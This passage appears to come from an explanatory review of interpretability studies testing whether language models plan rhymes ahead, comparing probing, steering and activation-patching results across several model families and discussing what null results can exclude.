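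This is good evidence that one language model plans some of its rhymes. It combines several findings: the model represents the rhyme early, the ending and the words before it both depend on that representation, and the representation is located at the line break. Another model could have only some of these properties.

### Reading the rhyme in advance

The easiest finding to look for in other models is that information about the rhyme exists before the second line begins. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested for this in three families of open models, whose parameters anyone can download (Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3). They had each model complete 1,200 couplets, then tested whether a probe could predict the model's rhyme word from its activation at the line break.

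Ma and Rui compared this probe with one trained on the first token of the second line. If a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, the line-break probe should do clearly better, even though it is one token further from the rhyme. In Gemma-3, it did better at every size, and its advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in the models of up to 8 billion parameters, but clear in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of each family. (The number in such names is the approximate size in billions of parameters.)

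They also checked whether this was true of text in general. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

As with the chess probe, being able to read a future rhyme from a model's activations is weak evidence of planning. Ma and Rui point out that the activations at the line break may only collect information about the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simpler example. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict its future outputs, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

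### Steering the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it meets two causal conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that fit the later one.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran the widest test of the first condition, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, as Sandmann and colleagues had on Leela. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they proceeded as follows:

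1. They ran the model on 85 first lines ending in "-ing" and averaged the activations at the last word.
2. They did the same for 85 first lines ending in "-ight".
3. They subtracted the first average from the second and multiplied the difference by 1.5.
4. They gave the model a new line ending in "-ing", added the result to the activation at its last word, and let the model write the second line.

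With the best choice of layer, steering changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In most of them, the steered lines matched the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes correctly.

However, the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, which is where the steering is applied. A model that improvises could retrieve this word only when it needs a rhyme. If steering has replaced the "-ing" sound with "-ight", the model will retrieve "-ight" and rhyme with that, without having planned anything. The result shows that the rhyme depends on the activation at this word, which would be true whether or not the model plans.

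Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism similar to improvisation in the larger Qwen3 models. The model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. They normally rhyme up to about 60% of the time.

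They classify this as forward planning because a representation on the first line causes a word at the end of the second line. In the everyday sense, a planner chooses the word before writing the line, so the same mechanism would count as improvisation.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Backward planning separates the two strategies better, because a model can't write towards a rhyme that it hasn't chosen yet. The sign to look for is a change in the words leading up to the rhyme, as in one couplet from Maar and colleagues. After a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word onwards.

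To measure this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", a model will probably add "light", even with nothing to rhyme with. In all 23 models, the filled-in word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the models had written the line under steering, they filled in words that fit the new rhyme at similar rates. Maar and colleagues therefore concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, although more weakly than large ones.

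Hanna and Ameisen reached nearly the opposite conclusion for couplets. They had a model write the second line twice, once normally and once while steered towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each version. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme while it finished both lines. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so the words it had written under steering didn't make the rhyme more likely.

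Both teams studied Qwen3 models, so a difference between model families can't fully explain why their results differ. Their tests also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the only clue was the wording of the second line, and tested whether that wording favoured the rhyme more than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering, which gave the model a strong clue to the new rhyme regardless of the second line's wording, and tested whether the new words added anything. A model with a slight tendency to write towards the rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second.

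Something other than planning could also explain the positive result. A direction averaged over words like "light", "night" and "bright" probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound. It might make the model write about light, and a line about light often ends in one of those words anyway.

Both teams found clearer evidence of backward planning when models only had to plan one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" because of the noun that follows, a model must represent that noun before it writes the article. Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

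Removing the features for the planned noun made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an". Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models therefore have part of the mechanism, although they often choose the wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, through word association. When they held the model's other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared, so the effect normally passes through intermediate features that select the article.

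When Maar and colleagues steered models towards nouns that take a different article, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match in all 23 models. This result supports their claim about small models more directly than the couplets do, but it only involves planning one word ahead.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues set a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). A feature counts as a plan only if it promotes a later word that isn't in the prompt, and if weakening it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. When they applied this test to Gemma-2-2B with the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features passed. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, as expected if the model was improvising.

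The researchers tried only a few couplets, but on programming tasks the same model sometimes met the criterion for planning. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma, which left room to specify that element. When the researchers weakened features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. So Gemma-2-2B, a small model, sometimes plans in code by a strict criterion, but it seems to improvise a rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans.

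### The line break as the place of the plan

The most specific finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku was that its plan for the rhyme was located at the line break. When Maar and colleagues steered models at the line break instead of the last word, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui tested the line break position with activation patching. They used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on the "fright" version, replaced its activations at the line break in every layer with those from the "fear" version, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, 67% of the second lines switched to the other prompt's rhyme, compared with between 0% and 7% in the other 13 models.

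Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In the early layers, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30 of 62, that word's influence drops sharply, and the rhyme then depends mainly on the line break. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only what these heads had copied produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines, which was 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation at the best single layer.

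Two teams have found, by different methods, that the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B depends on the line break. This is the best evidence so far that Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't the only model that works this way. In Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, a probe can read the future rhyme at the line break, but patching that position switched the line to the patched-in rhyme in only 2% of cases. The model seems to take the rhyme from the original rhyme word instead.

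### Splitting one finding into three claims

Jacopin divided the result about Claude 3.5 Haiku into three claims that could succeed or fail separately in other models:

1. The intervention works at one position in the prompt and has no effect elsewhere.
2. That position is the line break before the rhyming line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

Only the second and third claims suggest that the model plans the rhyme in advance. The first would also be true of an improvising model, which would respond at a single position, just before the rhyme.

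He tested the claims on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The first claim held in all seven. But interventions had their largest effect at the last token before the rhyme word in six of them, and one token earlier in the seventh. Only two showed an effect large enough to change the text the model would write. Randomly chosen features usually had their largest effect at the last token too, although a much smaller one, so the location of the peak mostly reflects how close an intervention is to the output.

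The tests did not support the second and third claims. Interventions at the line break barely changed the probability of the injected word. Features that promote the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line.

A team that tested only the first claim could have announced a successful replication. Jacopin did something similar in an earlier paper, describing a peak just before the rhyme as a replication of the Claude 3.5 Haiku result.

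In Jacopin's first experiment, the prompts ended just before the rhyme word, so one could object that the models had nothing left to plan. He therefore ran a second experiment in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model wrote the whole last line. Using one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, he suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at the line break. The model then began 703 of 720 lines with "around", but the rhyme at the end mostly stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "out" still rhymes with the prompt.

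This experiment also shows how a counting rule can make a model appear to plan. The number of lines that ended in a rhyme for "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines qualified only because the model repeated the injected word. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this second rule after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the count he had specified beforehand, but the increase clearly depends on lines that contain the word he injected.

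### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study counted as evidence and what it found.

| Study | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break change the rhyme and the words before it | Planned-word features in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, in two versions | Weakening a feature for a later word changes the next word and those in between, and removes the later word | No planning on the carrot couplet; planning on 13 of 60 programming tasks |
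| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering changes the rhyme, and the second line favours it | Positive in all 23; a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | A representation causes a later word and makes the earlier words suit it | Planning one word ahead improves with size; little backward planning in couplets |
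| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | A probe reads the rhyme at the line break; patching there changes it | Readable in every Gemma-3 model and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3; patching works only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Features and interventions at the line break | No plan found there |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third column. A model that retrieves the rhyme word when it reaches the end of the line can pass a steering test at that word and fail a patching test at the line break. Both results would be correct, and they would look contradictory only because both tests are described as tests of "planning".

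Ma and Rui's results show how much the criterion matters, because they used one method on the same 14 models. Suppose we count a model as positive if patching changes the rhyme in at least 30% of lines. Then 12 of the 14 models (86%) pass with patching at the last word of the first line, but only one (7%) passes with patching at the line break.

The measured rate of planning within one model also depends on the criterion. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved, and labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label, and the team excluded ambiguous cases from its figures. Planning therefore accounts for 22% of the 60 tasks but 54% of the labelled ones. If the model also planned in every unlabelled task, the share would be 49 out of 60, or 82%. Because the sample includes only tasks the model solved, none of these figures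 describes its programming in general.

The phrase "a universal mechanism" goes beyond the evidence even under the broadest criterion. The 23 models are not independent random draws, because they come from four families and most are pairs of the same model in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. Even if the draws were independent, 23 successes would put the lower confidence limit on the share of models that succeed at about 85%. The result does make it unlikely that steerable rhymes are peculiar to a few large models.

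Model size explains another part of the disagreement. Rhyming and most measures of planning improve with size within a family, so we should expect weaker results from a study of models below 3 billion parameters than from a study of models with 30 billion. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B apparently doesn't. Ma and Rui don't establish which aspect of Gemma's design or training makes the difference.

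The tools also differ. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced which features had contributed to it. No such tracing tool existed for the transcoders that Jacopin used, so he searched for features by the words they promote. That method tends to find features that write a word immediately, and could miss features that represent a word for later use. The choice of feature matters even within one model. In Qwen3-0.6B, swapping one injected feature for another changed the maximum increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold. Even after the larger increase, the word's probability was only about 0.9%, so Jacopin recommends reporting absolute probabilities.

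Steering has a similar problem. Jacopin found that the length of the directions from Maar and colleagues' method varies more than tenfold between models. Multiplying each direction by 1.5 therefore pushes some models much harder than others, making comparisons between them less reliable.

### What a null result excludes

A null result is evidence that a mechanism is absent only to the extent that the test would have detected it. We can make this precise with the detection rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f* used earlier. If *p* is the probability of a plan before the test, then the probability after a negative result is

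*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a plan is as likely as not before the test (*p* = 0.5) and *f* = 0.05. If the test detects 95% of real plans, a negative result lowers the probability of a plan from 50% to 5%. If it detects only 30% of them, the probability falls only to 42%, so a negative result is only weak evidence against a plan.

Ma and Rui's patching results include an example of each kind. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 75% of lines. The method can therefore redirect this model's rhymes, so its failure at the line break is some evidence that the model keeps no plan there. In Qwen3-0.6B, patching the same word changed the rhyme in only 1% of lines, probably because such a small model seldom rhymes at all. A failure at the line break is therefore almost no evidence about where this model would keep a plan.

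Small positive rates also have to be compared with a baseline. Patching the line break gave the other rhyme in 7% of lines from Qwen3-14B, with a 95% interval of 3% to 14%. Interpreting that rate requires knowing how often unpatched lines end in the other rhyme by accident.

Jacopin's own patching test includes that comparison. He ran the test because patching doesn't use features. All his other tests relied on transcoders, so a critic could blame their negative results on badly chosen features.

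The test used pairs of four-line poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth line in each poem. Jacopin copied the activations at the line break after the third line from one poem into the other, in every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the last line. If the model stores its plan there, the last line should take the other poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying.

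The rates are 0.9% and 0.3%. If patching had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the test didn't detect an effect. According to Jacopin, the experiment could detect a redirection rate as small as 1.4%, or about 18 lines, so it could have missed a smaller effect. For comparison, the similar experiment on Gemma-3-27B redirected 67% of lines.

The 1.4% is a share of all lines, but without patching, only 357 of Gemma 2 2B's 1,260 lines (28%) had the rhyme that the poem required. Suppose that a plan at the line break determines a share *x* of these rhyming lines, and that a copied plan works as well as an original one. Patching would then redirect 0.28*x* of all lines, which reaches 1.4% when *x* is 0.05. So the test would probably have detected planning if it determined more than one in twenty of the model's rhymes, but not if it determined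 fewer.

The line break holds information about the third line's last word, since the activations Jacopin copied differed measurably between the poems. Patching also made the new line start with that word slightly more often (33 lines instead of 4), but it had no detectable effect on the rhyme several words later.

Jacopin ran three controls. Copying a poem's activations into itself changed nothing, copying from a poem with the same rhyme didn't significantly change the rhyme, and copying at a position before the poems differ changed nothing. These controls guard against false positives, but they don't show that his setup can redirect a rhyme when a plan does exist. To show that, he would need a model known to keep a plan at the line break. The success on Gemma-3-27B partly fills this gap because it shows that the general method can work.

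He considers three explanations for his negative results. The first is that his models may be too small to plan a line. He thinks Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger. His data are consistent with this explanation but can't be used to test it. The second is that the models do plan, but in a form that his transcoders don't reveal. The patching test removes the main support for this in Gemma 2 2B. It doesn't cover the other three models, partly because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work.

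The third explanation is that the models improvise. Jacopin considers it the simplest but calls it an inference from absence. An earlier version of his paper presented improvisation as a finding, but he withdrew that claim after reviewers objected that the evidence supported only "not recovered".

In Jacopin's test, the last word of the third line stayed in place, so the model could still take the rhyme from there. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B still planned well when they blocked its later tokens from attending to either the rhyme word or the line break alone, and failed only when they blocked both. Intervening at one position can therefore understate how early a model represents its rhyme, and a negative result at the line break doesn't rule out a plan that depends directly on the rhyme word.

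Jacopin's open question is how small a model can be and still show the whole finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the features at the line break. Whether the rhyme depends on the line break is a narrower question, and the answer seems to differ between model families. In Gemma 2, the dependence appears somewhere between 2.6 and 9 billion parameters, although the evidence at the two ends comes from different methods. In Gemma 3, it appears between 12 and 27 billion. Tests on Qwen3 up to 32 billion and Llama 3 up to 70 billion found no clear sign of it.
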